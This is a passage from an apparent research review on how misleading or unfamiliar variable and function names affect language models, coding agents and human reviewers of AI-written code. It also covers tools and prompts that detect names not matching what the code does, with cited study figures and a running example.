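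Misleading names also made models worse at predicting program outputs, but other kinds of renaming usually lowered accuracy more. Le and colleagues tested four kinds of new names on four models and two sets of programs, for eight comparisons. Names that look almost identical to each other caused the lowest accuracy in six of them, and misleading names in only one. DeepSeek V3, for example, predicted 90.0% of the ClassEval outputs correctly with the original names, 88.8% with misleading names and 69.3% with the lookalikes. The models were prompted to work through each program step by step, and for that it may matter more to tell variables apart than to know what they mean.

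When the researchers changed the inputs to the contest programs, GPT-4o sometimes gave the answer to the old input. It did this 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. Familiar names apparently helped it recall answers from its training data, which inflated its scores with the original names. Part of the loss with misleading names therefore came from reduced recall rather than worse understanding.

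*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found a clearer drop in accuracy from misleading names in small models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones, and SmolLM3-3B showed the same pattern. People who attempted the same 20 functions were only slightly less accurate with misleading names. The other five models got at most a quarter of the answers right, so their results are weak evidence.

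The models' confidence would not have been a useful warning. On a separate set of 50 problems, the models were more confident in their wrong answers with misleading names than with meaningless ones on 24 problems, and less confident on 26.

### Names in code that a model learns from

A coding agent often reads existing functions before it writes a new one. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* measured how the names in example functions affect the code a model writes. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini solved.

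| Variable names in the examples | LeetCode exercises, Python | Tasks in real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 37.9% |
| Short and accurate, chosen by a model | 77.9% | 27.9% |
| Placeholders such as `var0` | 61.9% | 31.7% |
| Common names, assigned regardless of meaning | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| No example given | 39.8% | 14.9% |

For the LeetCode exercises, the example was a correct solution to the same problem, so the model only needed to recognize and reuse it. With misleading names in the example, the model still failed 44% of the time. Across four models and three sets of tasks, models did worse with misleading names than with placeholders in 11 of 12 comparisons. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved fewer of the real-project tasks when given examples with misleading names than when given no examples.

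When the examples were other functions from the same real project, short, accurate names did worse than placeholders for all four models, so inaccuracy can't fully explain the real-project results. The study suggests that names work best when they resemble the originals, and real projects tend to use longer names than contest code does. Renaming a function's variables accurately may make the function less useful to an agent if the new words don't match the rest of the project.

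### Models that judge other models' code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models to decide whether programs were correct, without tests or a reference solution. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution. They replaced the variable names with 24 random letters.

Random names made the judges more lenient in most cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 80.7% of the faulty Python programs with their original names and 69.0% with random ones. The share of correct programs it accepted rose from 64.2% to 73.0%. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more random letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names look sophisticated to a model. Another possible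 explanation is that a fault is harder to spot when the names don't indicate what each line was meant to do.

Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. With random names, Gemini's accuracy on faulty Python programs fell by 7.4 points when it wrote test cases first, compared with 11.7 points when it didn't.

These names were meaningless rather than misleading. The closest thing to a false name in the study was a comment describing the wrong task, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by up to 26.7 points. A false function name might have a similar effect, but a comment describes the code more explicitly, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate for names.

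Newer models make far fewer mistakes when reviewing short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of correct ones. In the earlier study, GPT-4o accepted 37% of the faulty Python programs, but the two studies used different programs. Farrag didn't change any names, so it is still unknown whether a misleading name would change these models' verdicts.

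### Do newer models have the same weakness?

No one seems to have published a repeat of Face/Off, or of the experiment on code judges, with the leading models of 2026. A few studies of fairly recent models come close.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python programs with common names drawn at random from 50 large projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting outputs fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to about 76%. But GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 80% when the researchers kept the names and changed only the inputs, so its problem wasn't specific to names. The researchers used each model's default settings, which may have limited how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. Gemini's result shows that a model can be almost unaffected by irrelevant names on small programs.

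A model can understand code and still keep a misleading name in it. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports a case study of two programs in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed wrong names in readable code but kept them when it rebuilt scrambled code, even while its comments described the code correctly.

The best evidence on coding agents comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They gave agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects and consistently replaced the projects' own names, including file and folder names. `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, might become `LedgerSuite`, and the bug report would use the new name too.

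| Model | Bugs fixed, original names | Bugs fixed, new names | Increase in actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

Changing the names did more damage than rewording the bug report, reordering the code or rewriting the lines around the bug. When the researchers made all these changes together, more than 80% of the extra actions went to searching, reading and trying things out rather than editing or testing. In one Django case, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. Agents use names to find their way around a project, which the loop described above depends on.

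Much of this loss may come from memory, however, because the projects are famous and the models had probably seen many of these bugs and their fixes during training. Chen and colleagues therefore applied all their changes to 110 bugs from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model fixed 17.3% of them both with and without the changes, though with the changes it took 8% more actions and read 22% more text. The sample and the number of fixes are too small to rule out a moderate loss.

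The newer bugs are probably the better guide to AI-written code, because no model can have memorized names that an agent has just invented. But Chen and colleagues' new names were only unfamiliar, and a false name may give an agent, like a human reader, less reason to check the code than an unfamiliar one.

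## Whether plausible names give reviewers false confidence

Before a change becomes part of a project, another developer often reviews it as a pull request and approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Coding agents now submit pull requests too. If their code has clear, conventional names, reviewers may trust it more than they should.

This worry combines three claims:

1. Good-looking names make reviewers more confident that the code is right.
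2. Reviewers then check the body less.
3. More faults get through.

Each claim could be true without the others. Good names can raise confidence by helping people understand the code, in which case the confidence is justified. A misleading name could also cause someone who reads every line to miss a fault, because it changes how they interpret the code.

| Claim | Tested on names? | Tested on other text attached to code? |
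|---|---|---|
| More confidence | Only with names that were mostly accurate | Yes, with comments |
| Less checking | Not directly | Only indirectly, through time taken |
| More missed faults | In small studies of misleading names, but not in code review | Yes, with comments on assertions |

In a study by Lawrie and colleagues, readers were more confident when identifiers were full words than when they were single letters, but they also described the code better. In a study by Avidan and Feitelson, the names in `replaceChars` misled two readers. This is closer to false confidence, but nobody measured how closely those two read the function's body.

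### Judging assertions written by a model

The best evidence on the first and third claims comes from a study of assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if some condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave short functions to 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with a description and an assertion that an older OpenAI model had written about the function's result. Participants assumed the function was correct and judged whether the assertion was too.

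One function returns a sorted list of the items that two lists share, without duplicates. This is its incorrect assertion, with the variables renamed:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

If the lists are `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion finds 1 twice in the first list, builds `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognized that it was right. This was the largest gap among the 26 functions, and each assertion received only about 14 answers on average.

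| Assertion | Judged accurately | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

Average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether the participant was right. Experience with programming, Python or assertions didn't predict accuracy.

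Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they judged 74% of the correct ones and 49% of the incorrect ones accurately. They accepted about 62% overall, and someone accepting assertions at random at that rate would have judged about 62% of the correct ones and 38% of the incorrect ones accurately. Reading the code therefore added about 11 points to accuracy on each type, and the 25-point gap in accuracy between the two types reflects a general readiness to accept assertions.

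That readiness may have nothing to do with AI, because the experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased toward accepting AI output, or that proving a statement wrong may take more work. People took longest when they caught a bad assertion, which fits the second explanation. The researchers had designed the experiment to study comments and noticed this gap during early analysis, so they hadn't set out to test it.

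Most of the assertions had an explanatory comment. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, and others were wrong, too strict or incomplete. An incomplete comment for the function above might mention that the result is sorted and contains shared items, but leave out the ban on duplicates.

Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were exact. People who saw incomplete comments were right 54% of the time, and those who saw no comment were right 63% of the time. The statistically significant drop in accuracy was relative to exact comments (p = 0.037), and it would not have been significant at the 5% level after a strict correction for even two comparisons. There is stronger evidence that incomplete comments raised confidence, which averaged 4.25 with incomplete comments and 3.99 with none (p = 0.005).

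People typically took 94 seconds without a comment and between 105 and 115 seconds with one. Some of the extra time must have been spent reading the comment, so these figures don't show whether people checked the assertion more or less closely.

### How far assertions and comments can stand in for names

The name `get_expired_sessions` is most like an incomplete comment. It describes part of what the code does but leaves out the deletion, which is important. Neither the name nor a comment affects how the program runs, so the only way to find such an omission is to compare the words with the code.

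The parallel is weaker in other ways. Participants knew they had to judge the assertion, whereas a reviewer is usually focused on the code and isn't asked whether each name is true, which could make a false name easier to miss. But an assertion can involve tricky logic, while a reader who thinks to check `get` only has to notice one `del` line. The comments also described the assertions rather than the functions, which were known to be correct, whereas in a real review the function itself is in doubt.

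The 49% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would catch a false name. The confidence result seems more likely to apply to names, because comparing a short description with code is much the same problem whether the description is a comment or a name.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people real code changes, each with an AI model's recommendation to accept or reject it. People reported the most trust when the recommendation came with detailed explanations (3.99 out of 5), but they followed it most often (89% of the time) when they saw only the review comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations prompted people to question the recommendation. If so, a name could be more persuasive than a paragraph of explanation because it gives the reader less to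 disagree with, though nobody has tested this.

Specific text can also reduce overconfidence. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that developers overestimated the correctness of AI-written code by about 23 percentage points. Those who had spelled out constraints and edge cases in their requirements were much more cautious, even though their code performed better. They had a list of things to check, and a function's name is too short to provide one.

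### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

If reviewers already distrust AI-written code, good names may not be enough to make them trust it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. High or very high initial trust was reported by 15.5% for AI-authored pull requests and 52.7% for human-authored ones. Of the respondents, 65% trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-authored ones more.

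Respondents also chose the cues that influence their initial trust. A dash means the survey didn't offer the cue for that kind of author.

| Cue | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Author's track record | 77.9% | – |
| Author's experience | 59.6% | – |
| Author's or prompter's familiarity with that part of the project | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Expertise of the person who prompted the AI | – | 57.5% |
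| Reputation of the AI tool | – | 32.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report no figures for cues about names, so we can't tell from their survey how much weight reviewers give to names. Asking reviewers about names might not help much, since people may not notice that a name has influenced them.

Some respondents described a similar problem in their own words. Of the 158 who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 46 said that the code can look clean or convincing and still be wrong, so these reviewers at least know about the risk. Missing knowledge of the project was a more common complaint, with 64 mentions.

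### Why distrust need not mean closer reading

The survey recorded what people said about their own habits. The question about human authors also always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to draw a contrast.

Even taken at face value, the answers don't show closer reading in every respect. Respondents chose about as many ways of verifying difficult logic for AI-authored changes as for human-authored ones (2.90 and 3.03 on average). Between human-authored and AI-authored changes, the share who run or inspect tests rose from 52% to 65%, while the share who trace the code in their heads fell from 56% to 46%. Tracing is most likely to expose a name that doesn't fit the body. A test can pass without exposing the mismatch, as `test_limit_is_respected` did in the earlier example.

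Other answers suggest that reviewers take more care with AI-authored changes. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough, 55% of respondents chose their own reasoning through the critical cases when the change was AI-authored, compared with 29% when it was human-authored. A reviewer who actually reasoned through the critical cases of `get_expired_sessions` would probably find the deletion.

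Distrustful reviewers may also ask for more explanation. In *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without an explanation, even after the code had passed automated checks. The difference was largest for changes meant to preserve behavior, which include renaming. But an explanation gives the reviewer more text to believe or check, and in the assertion experiment even exact comments didn't improve people's judgment.

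In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Parts of the files were labeled as written by an AI tool, but humans had written all the code, and other participants saw each labeled part without its label. People looked at labeled code for longer, by up to 60% for a complex 25-line section. But the average distance their eyes jumped between pauses didn't change. Shorter jumps usually indicate more detailed reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough, although many said they had been. That conclusion may be slightly harsh, because reading a section a second time in the same way is still a second check.

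Twelve of the 32 said they applied different criteria to the labeled code. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more quality problems, so they focused on concerns like readability and coding conventions. The name `get_expired_sessions` would easily pass that kind of review.

Labeling a revision as human or AI may not change a reviewer's final decision. In an experiment with 385 participants, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically supported difference between the two labels. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which is when the researchers had expected them to rely more on quick judgments. Reviewers could base such judgments partly on familiar names, but the experiment didn't examine names.

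Reviewers' habits also change over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving. However, they did not measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

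Many changes get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Another person had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, but the rate fell below 30% for a group it calls "fleet operators". Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied a different set of GitHub projects in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. Misleading names may confuse those agents too.

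### The nearest experiments on names

No published eye-tracking or review experiment seems to have varied only the names in AI-written code, though a few come close.

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning system called DIRTY, which predicts variable names and types for decompiled code. A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code, usually without the original names. DIRTY's predictions didn't significantly improve participants' speed or accuracy, but participants preferred the code that had them. This fits the idea that names can make code more appealing without making it easier to understand. However, preferring a version doesn't mean being overconfident about it, and the preference may have come partly from the types, since the experiment changed both.

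Khojah and colleagues planted a badly named function in each of two files, along with other problems. One of these functions, `celsius_to_kelvin`, also had a description saying that it converted Celsius to Fahrenheit. They chose not to score whether anyone noticed the planted problems, which limits the study's use for this question.

In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers judged whether Java code was trustworthy and fit for reuse after researchers had introduced errors into its readability, organization and stated source. Their eyes paused more often on the altered code. Poor presentation may therefore prompt extra checking, which is the second claim in reverse. Readability covers much more than names, though.

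### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty code with three sets of names: flattering names that describe what the code was supposed to do, accurate names that describe what it does, and neutral names that suggest neither.

The running example could be one of the tasks. Its written requirement would be to return up to a given number of sessions that have been idle for 30 minutes, without changing the store. The code violates this requirement by ignoring the number and deleting the sessions.

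| Part of the code | Accurate | Neutral | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | `remove_idle_sessions` | `process_sessions` | `get_expired_sessions` |
| Third parameter | `unused` | `value` | `limit` |
| List it returns | `removed` | `items` | `expired` |

Accurate names for faulty code partly reveal the fault, since a reviewer can see that `remove` doesn't match the requirement before reading the body. If reviewers found more faults in code with accurate names than in code with flattering ones, the accurate names might have helped, the flattering ones might have done harm, or both. The neutral version is essential because comparing each of the others with it would separate the two effects.

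Each reviewer would see a given piece of code only once, with the versions and their order rotated between reviewers. The code would have no comments, because those could also mislead reviewers. Some of the code would have to be correct. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, and reviewers who kept finding faults would soon suspect every name.

Researchers would need to record three things:

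- **Faults found:** The reviewer has to describe the fault, because a rejection could be for some other reason.
- **Time on the body:** An eye tracker can separate this from time spent on the function's first line. A cheaper option is the seven-line reading window that Schankin and colleagues used.
- **Confidence:** Reviewers rate it after each verdict. The most important ratings are those from reviews that missed a fault.

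*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) measured similar things with 29 professional developers, who reviewed code with and without automatically generated reviews. So the measurements are practical, but an experiment on names might need many more people. The usual estimate of how many reviews each version needs is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that reviewers find with two sets of names, and 7.84 corresponds to the 5% significance cutoff and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If flattering names lowered the share from 50% to 40%, detecting the drop would take about 384 reviews per version. Kaufman and Murali found in a pilot that people began to lose attention after ten tasks. If each person reviewed ten pieces, six faulty and four correct, they would supply two reviews per version, so the experiment would need about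 192 people. About 45 people would be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 30%. These figures treat every review as independent, so they are only a rough guide.

Feitelson warns that experimenters can overlook misleading names, so a separate group of developers should first read only the opening line of each function and say what they expect the function to do. Several people should judge each name, since developers don't fully agree about naming. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), developers' agreement on whether names made code clearer was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for readability in general, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

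All three claims would gain support if reviewers were more confident, spent less time on the body and missed more faults with flattering names than with neutral ones. If they missed more faults but spent just as long on the body, telling them to read more carefully would probably help little, and it would make more sense to hide the names during a first reading or correct them before the review.

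## Detecting names that do not match the code automatically

A reviewer can correct a misleading name before relying on it only if a person or tool points it out. A detector is a tool that checks whether a name conflicts with the code behind it. The detectors that raise few false alarms look for narrow kinds of mismatch. More general detectors raise so many false alarms that developers would probably stop reading their warnings.

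Precision is the share of a detector's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of bad names it catches. The table gives each method's likely result on `get_expired_sessions`, which deletes every session it returns and ignores its `limit` parameter. These are predictions based on how the methods work, since nobody has run them on this function.

| Method | Input | Deletion behind `get` | Ignored `limit` |
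|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed naming rules | Names, declared types, comments, body structure | Missed | Missed |
| Linter check for unused parameters | The function's text | Missed | Caught |
| Comparison with similar functions | Name, body, a large collection of other code | Possibly caught | Missed |
| Neural name predictors and classifiers | Name, body, sometimes the surrounding code | Possibly caught | Probably missed |
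| Language model as judge | Name, body, instructions | Depends on model and prompt | Depends on model and prompt |
| Blind description | Body with its names removed, then the name | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Check of variables' values | Variable names and values during a run | Missed | Missed |
| Before-and-after test | The running function and example data | Caught | Caught if enough sessions are idle |

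### Fixed rules for names and types

*IDEAL* (Peruma, Arnaoudova and Newman, 2021) presents a tool of the same name, based on the catalogue of linguistic antipatterns. The tool splits each name into words, labels their parts of speech, and reads the code's declared types, comments and structure. It then checks this information against 19 rules, 17 of them from the original catalogue, and reports which names break which rules.

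The rule for a "get" method that does more than fetch has five conditions, and a method must meet all of them:

- Its name starts with "get".
- Code outside the class can call it, or at least code in related classes can.
- Its name contains the name of one of the class's attributes.
- It returns the same type of value as that attribute.
- Its body contains a conditional statement, such as an `if`.

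Peruma and colleagues evaluated IDEAL on Java and C#. If the session function were a public Java method called `getExpiredSessions`, it would meet the first, second and fifth conditions. But the sessions arrive through a parameter, so the class may have no matching attribute. If it did have one, the attribute would hold a map, while the method would return a list. IDEAL would therefore raise no alarm, and none of the five conditions concerns deletion anyway.

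IDEAL would also miss the ignored `limit`. One of its rules checks for conditions that a name or comment describes but the body lacks. Even if a comment mentioned the limit, the `if` that checks the idle time would satisfy this rule. IDEAL's most likely warning is about `store`, one of the harmless names, because it is a singular word for a collection.

The researchers ran IDEAL on four open-source projects and checked 2,019 of its 13,740 warnings by hand. Precision averaged 75% across the rules but varied widely. All 34 of the "get" warnings they checked were correct, compared with 12% of the warnings about a comment that contradicts a method's signature. In one false alarm, IDEAL treated "get" and "result" as opposites and flagged a method called `GetCompletionResult` that returned a `CompletionResult`.

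About two thirds of the warnings came from two rules about singular and plural names, and those warnings were nearly always right. However, the researchers counted a warning as right if they agreed only that the name broke the rule, so the warning about `store` would probably count as right. They also didn't count the mismatches that IDEAL missed in the four projects.

An ordinary linter can catch `limit` without interpreting the name, because the function body never uses that parameter. Many of the linter's other warnings would flag harmless code.

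### Learning from other people's names

Somebody has to think of each fixed rule in advance, but other detectors learn from large amounts of existing code which names usually go with which method bodies. *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main designs.

A retrieval detector looks for similar functions. The one that Liu, Kim and colleagues published in 2019 works roughly like this:

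1. It converts every method body and every name in its collection into a list of numbers, so that similar ones get similar numbers.
2. It finds the body closest to the one under test and takes that method's name.
3. It finds the name closest to the one under test.
4. It compares the first words of these two names and raises an alarm if they differ.

For the session function, the closest name might be `getExpiredTokens`. If the closest body belonged to `removeStaleEntries`, the detector would compare "get" with "remove" and flag the name. But the `del` line is only a small part of the body, and many functions loop over a collection and return the matching items. The closest body could easily belong to `getActiveUsers`, in which case the name would pass. Either way, the detector does not check `limit`.

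A generation detector predicts a name from the function's body, often using details such as the parameter types and the class name, and counts the words that the prediction shares with the real name. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these detectors raised an alarm when the similarity was below a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the detector. Suppose a function named `getExpiredSessions` removes the expired sessions. If the detector predicted `removeExpiredSessions`, two of the three words would match, and it would correctly raise an alarm. If the function only read the store, the detector might predict `fetchExpiredSessions`, and it would raise a false alarm because again only two of the three words would match.

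A classifier can skip the prediction step and directly label whether a name matches its body. *A Context-based Automated Approach for Method Name Consistency Checking and Suggestion* (2021) presents DeepName, a classifier that also uses the method's callers, the methods it calls, and the names in its class. In *DeepIaC* (2020), Borovits, Dalla Palma and colleagues applied a similar idea to scripts that set up servers and reported accuracy between 78.5% and 91.5%.

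These designs are best suited to names with the wrong verb. Kim (2025) describes a real code review in which a method called `register` created and returned a new object. The name suggests storing something, and the reviewer proposed `generateToken` instead.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

Earlier tests had used equal numbers of good and bad names, although bad names are much rarer in real projects. Wang and colleagues therefore built a more realistic benchmark from 430 well-maintained Java projects. They looked for methods that developers had renamed without changing the body, and treated the old name as potentially bad. Developers had made many of these changes for other reasons, such as to fix a typo or replace a word with a synonym. After manual checks, 2,443 bad names remained. The benchmark also includes 1,296,743 names that had stayed unchanged, about 531 for every bad name.

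They then tested five detectors from 2016 to 2022. IRMCC is the retrieval detector described above, and the other four generate names.

| Detector | Bad names caught | Good names wrongly flagged | Precision, equal numbers | Precision, realistic numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMCC | 70% | 58% | 54.4% | 0.3% |
| CAN | 96% | 81% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| MNire | 92% | 71% | 56.4% | 0.3% |
| Cognac | 93% | 81% | 53.3% | 0.5% |
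| GTNM | 84% | 66% | 55.1% | 0.4% |

The results were poor even on the data with equal numbers of matching and mismatched names, because flagging every name would have given a precision of 50%. On the realistic data, a detector that flagged nothing would have classified 99.8% of the names correctly.

The precision figures in the last column are probably too low, though. The researchers checked a sample of 383 supposedly good names and disagreed with the label for 17 of them, or 4.4%. At that rate, the benchmark's good names include about 57,000 bad ones, over 20 times as many as it labels bad. Some of the alarms counted as false were therefore correct. But MNire flagged about 920,000 of the supposedly good names, so even if it caught all 57,000 bad ones, only about 6% of its alarms would be right.

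The retrieval detector failed mostly because it retrieved the wrong method bodies. For a method called `removeLock`, the closest match was `createButtonBar`. Both call the parent class's version of the same method, run one more line and return the result. In other cases, the detector found a body that did the same job under another name, such as `close` for `shutdown`. It also classified only 11% of the sampled methods with loops correctly, and the session function has a loop.

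Detectors that generate a name and compare it with the existing one relied on matching words, so they treated "accept" and "receive" as a conflict. They also predicted names badly. Wang and colleagues found that GTNM, one of these detectors, flagged 314 of 332 bad names, but its suggestion matched the developers' correction for only 62. It seems to have caught most bad names because its suggestions differed from most existing names.

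Sixteen of the 18 bad names that GTNM missed described the method accurately but left something out, as did about a third of all the bad names in the benchmark. One of the 16 was `getConnectionFactory`, which the developers had renamed `getOrCreateConnectionFactory`. `get_expired_sessions` has a similar fault, since the function does return the sessions but its name leaves out the deletion.

The benchmark covers only Java, and it can't include bad names that developers fixed before saving their changes or never fixed. Wang and colleagues report that projects accepted 73 of 100 renames proposed with the 2019 detector, although accepting a better name doesn't prove that the old one was misleading.

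### Why most alarms are false when bad names are rare

Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, 20 of them misnamed, and a detector catches 80% of the misnamed functions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. This detector would be far better than any in the table.

| | Functions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misnamed | 20 | 16 |
| Correctly named | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 114 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, about 14%, are right. In general, if b is the share of functions that are misnamed, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of good names it flags:

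Precision = r × b ÷ [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

The 2% in this example is made up, but it lies between the 0.2% that Wang and colleagues labeled bad and the 4% to 5% that their sample suggests. Raising recall from 80% to 100% would add only four correct alarms. At 80% recall, at least half the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than 16 of the 980 good names, or 1.6%.

### Asking a language model to judge the name

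A language model needs no special training to detect names that do not match the code. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Detect Naming Bugs in Java Methods* (Nishiura, Matsutomo and Monden, 2025) tests several ways of using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on 1,268 Java methods, half with names that developers had later corrected. The table gives GPT-4o mini's results when it read ordinary Java code.

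| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| See name and body, judge whether the name is clear enough | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| See the body without the method's name, suggest a name, compare first words | 62% | 58% | 82% |
| See name and body, judge whether the name is "clearly inappropriate" | 74% | 87% | 55% |

The first prompt did no better than guessing. It asked whether everyone would understand the name, but a name like `get_expired_sessions` can be clear even when it doesn't describe what the function does.

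Nishiura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.68 for the second method, where F1 combines precision and recall. That roughly matched the best earlier detector, but flagging every method would have scored 0.67.

The stricter prompt is the most promising, though its success depended on the format of the code. When the model read a list of syntax elements instead of Java, recall fell to 17%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The 87% precision was also measured on equal numbers of good and bad names, and it implies that the model flagged about 8% of the good ones. In the project with 20 misnamed functions out of 1,000, the model would correctly flag 11 functions and wrongly flag 78, so about 12% of its warnings would be right.

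Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better. But names pose another difficulty because they always leave out most of what the code does, and they leave out more than most documentation. *DocPrism* (2025), a study of documentation, reports that plain prompting flagged 98% of cases as inconsistent because the model treated ordinary gaps between a general description and detailed code as conflicts. Making the model categorize each difference and then filtering the results cut the share flagged to 14% and raised accuracy from 14% to 94%.

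Models and people also use different standards for calling a name incorrect. In *DecompileBench* (2025), a model rating the names in decompiled code tended to call a name incorrect if its meaning was slightly off, while human raters did so only if it was misleading. Their agreement on incorrect names was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model judging a name can also be misled by it. Models that read code tend to follow false names, although Le and colleagues found reasoning-tuned models more robust. A judge may approve the name `get_expired_sessions` because the function does return sessions, and the variable `expired` inside the function would seem to confirm the name. If the same model wrote the code, whatever led it to choose the name may also lead it to approve it.

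### Describing the code without its names

A blind check would keep the name away from the model that reads the code. It would have three steps:

1. A program replaces the names of the function, its parameters and its local variables with placeholders, and removes the comments.
2. A model describes what the code returns, what it changes and which inputs it uses.
3. A second model, which sees only the description and the original names, looks for anything that would surprise a programmer who had relied on those names.

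After the first step, the running example looks like this:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    d = []
    for e, g in list(a.items()):
        if b - g.last_seen > 30 * 60:
            d.append(g)
            del a[e]
    return d
```

A good description would be "Removes every item last seen more than 30 minutes ago from `a` and returns the removed items. Never uses `c`." Comparing this with the original names shows that the function deletes items despite the `get` in its name, and that it ignores `limit`. The second model never sees the body, so the name can't cause it to misread the code. It still has to ignore details that a name can harmlessly omit, such as the 30 minutes, or it will flag almost everything.

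Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but no one seems to have tested all of it. Nishiura and colleagues hid the method's name and had the model suggest another. Their sample prompt for the versions that used syntax elements also replaces a variable's name with `integerVar`. They compared only the first words of the two names, so a correct suggestion such as `evict` would count against an accurate name such as `remove`. When they let a model decide whether the first words were synonyms, precision rose slightly and recall fell.

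In *Understanding before Naming!*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing code first leads to better names. Five models named Java and Python functions either directly or after writing a summary. The same five models then scored the names, and those based on summaries scored better overall. These scores had agreed with human raters more closely than the usual counts of matching words did. Some summaries were inaccurate, which in a blind check would cause a false alarm or a missed mismatch. The researchers improved the results by having the model identify the code's purpose, its main action and the thing it acts on. A detector would also need the model to identify side effects, since it could reasonably decide that the main action here is collecting sessions.

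Hiding names removes useful information when the names are good. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models tried to recognize known algorithms in code. Replacing the names with random ones lowered recall by 4 to 5 percentage points but raised precision, perhaps because a method called `sort` could no longer mislead the models about which algorithm it contained. This is encouraging for a blind check, though recognizing a standard algorithm is easier than describing unfamiliar business code.

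### Checks that run the code

Nalin (Patra and Pradel, 2021) is a tool that compares the names of variables in a Python program with the values they hold while it runs. It records each assignment, including the variable's name and the value's text, type and size. A neural network then estimates whether the name and value belong together.

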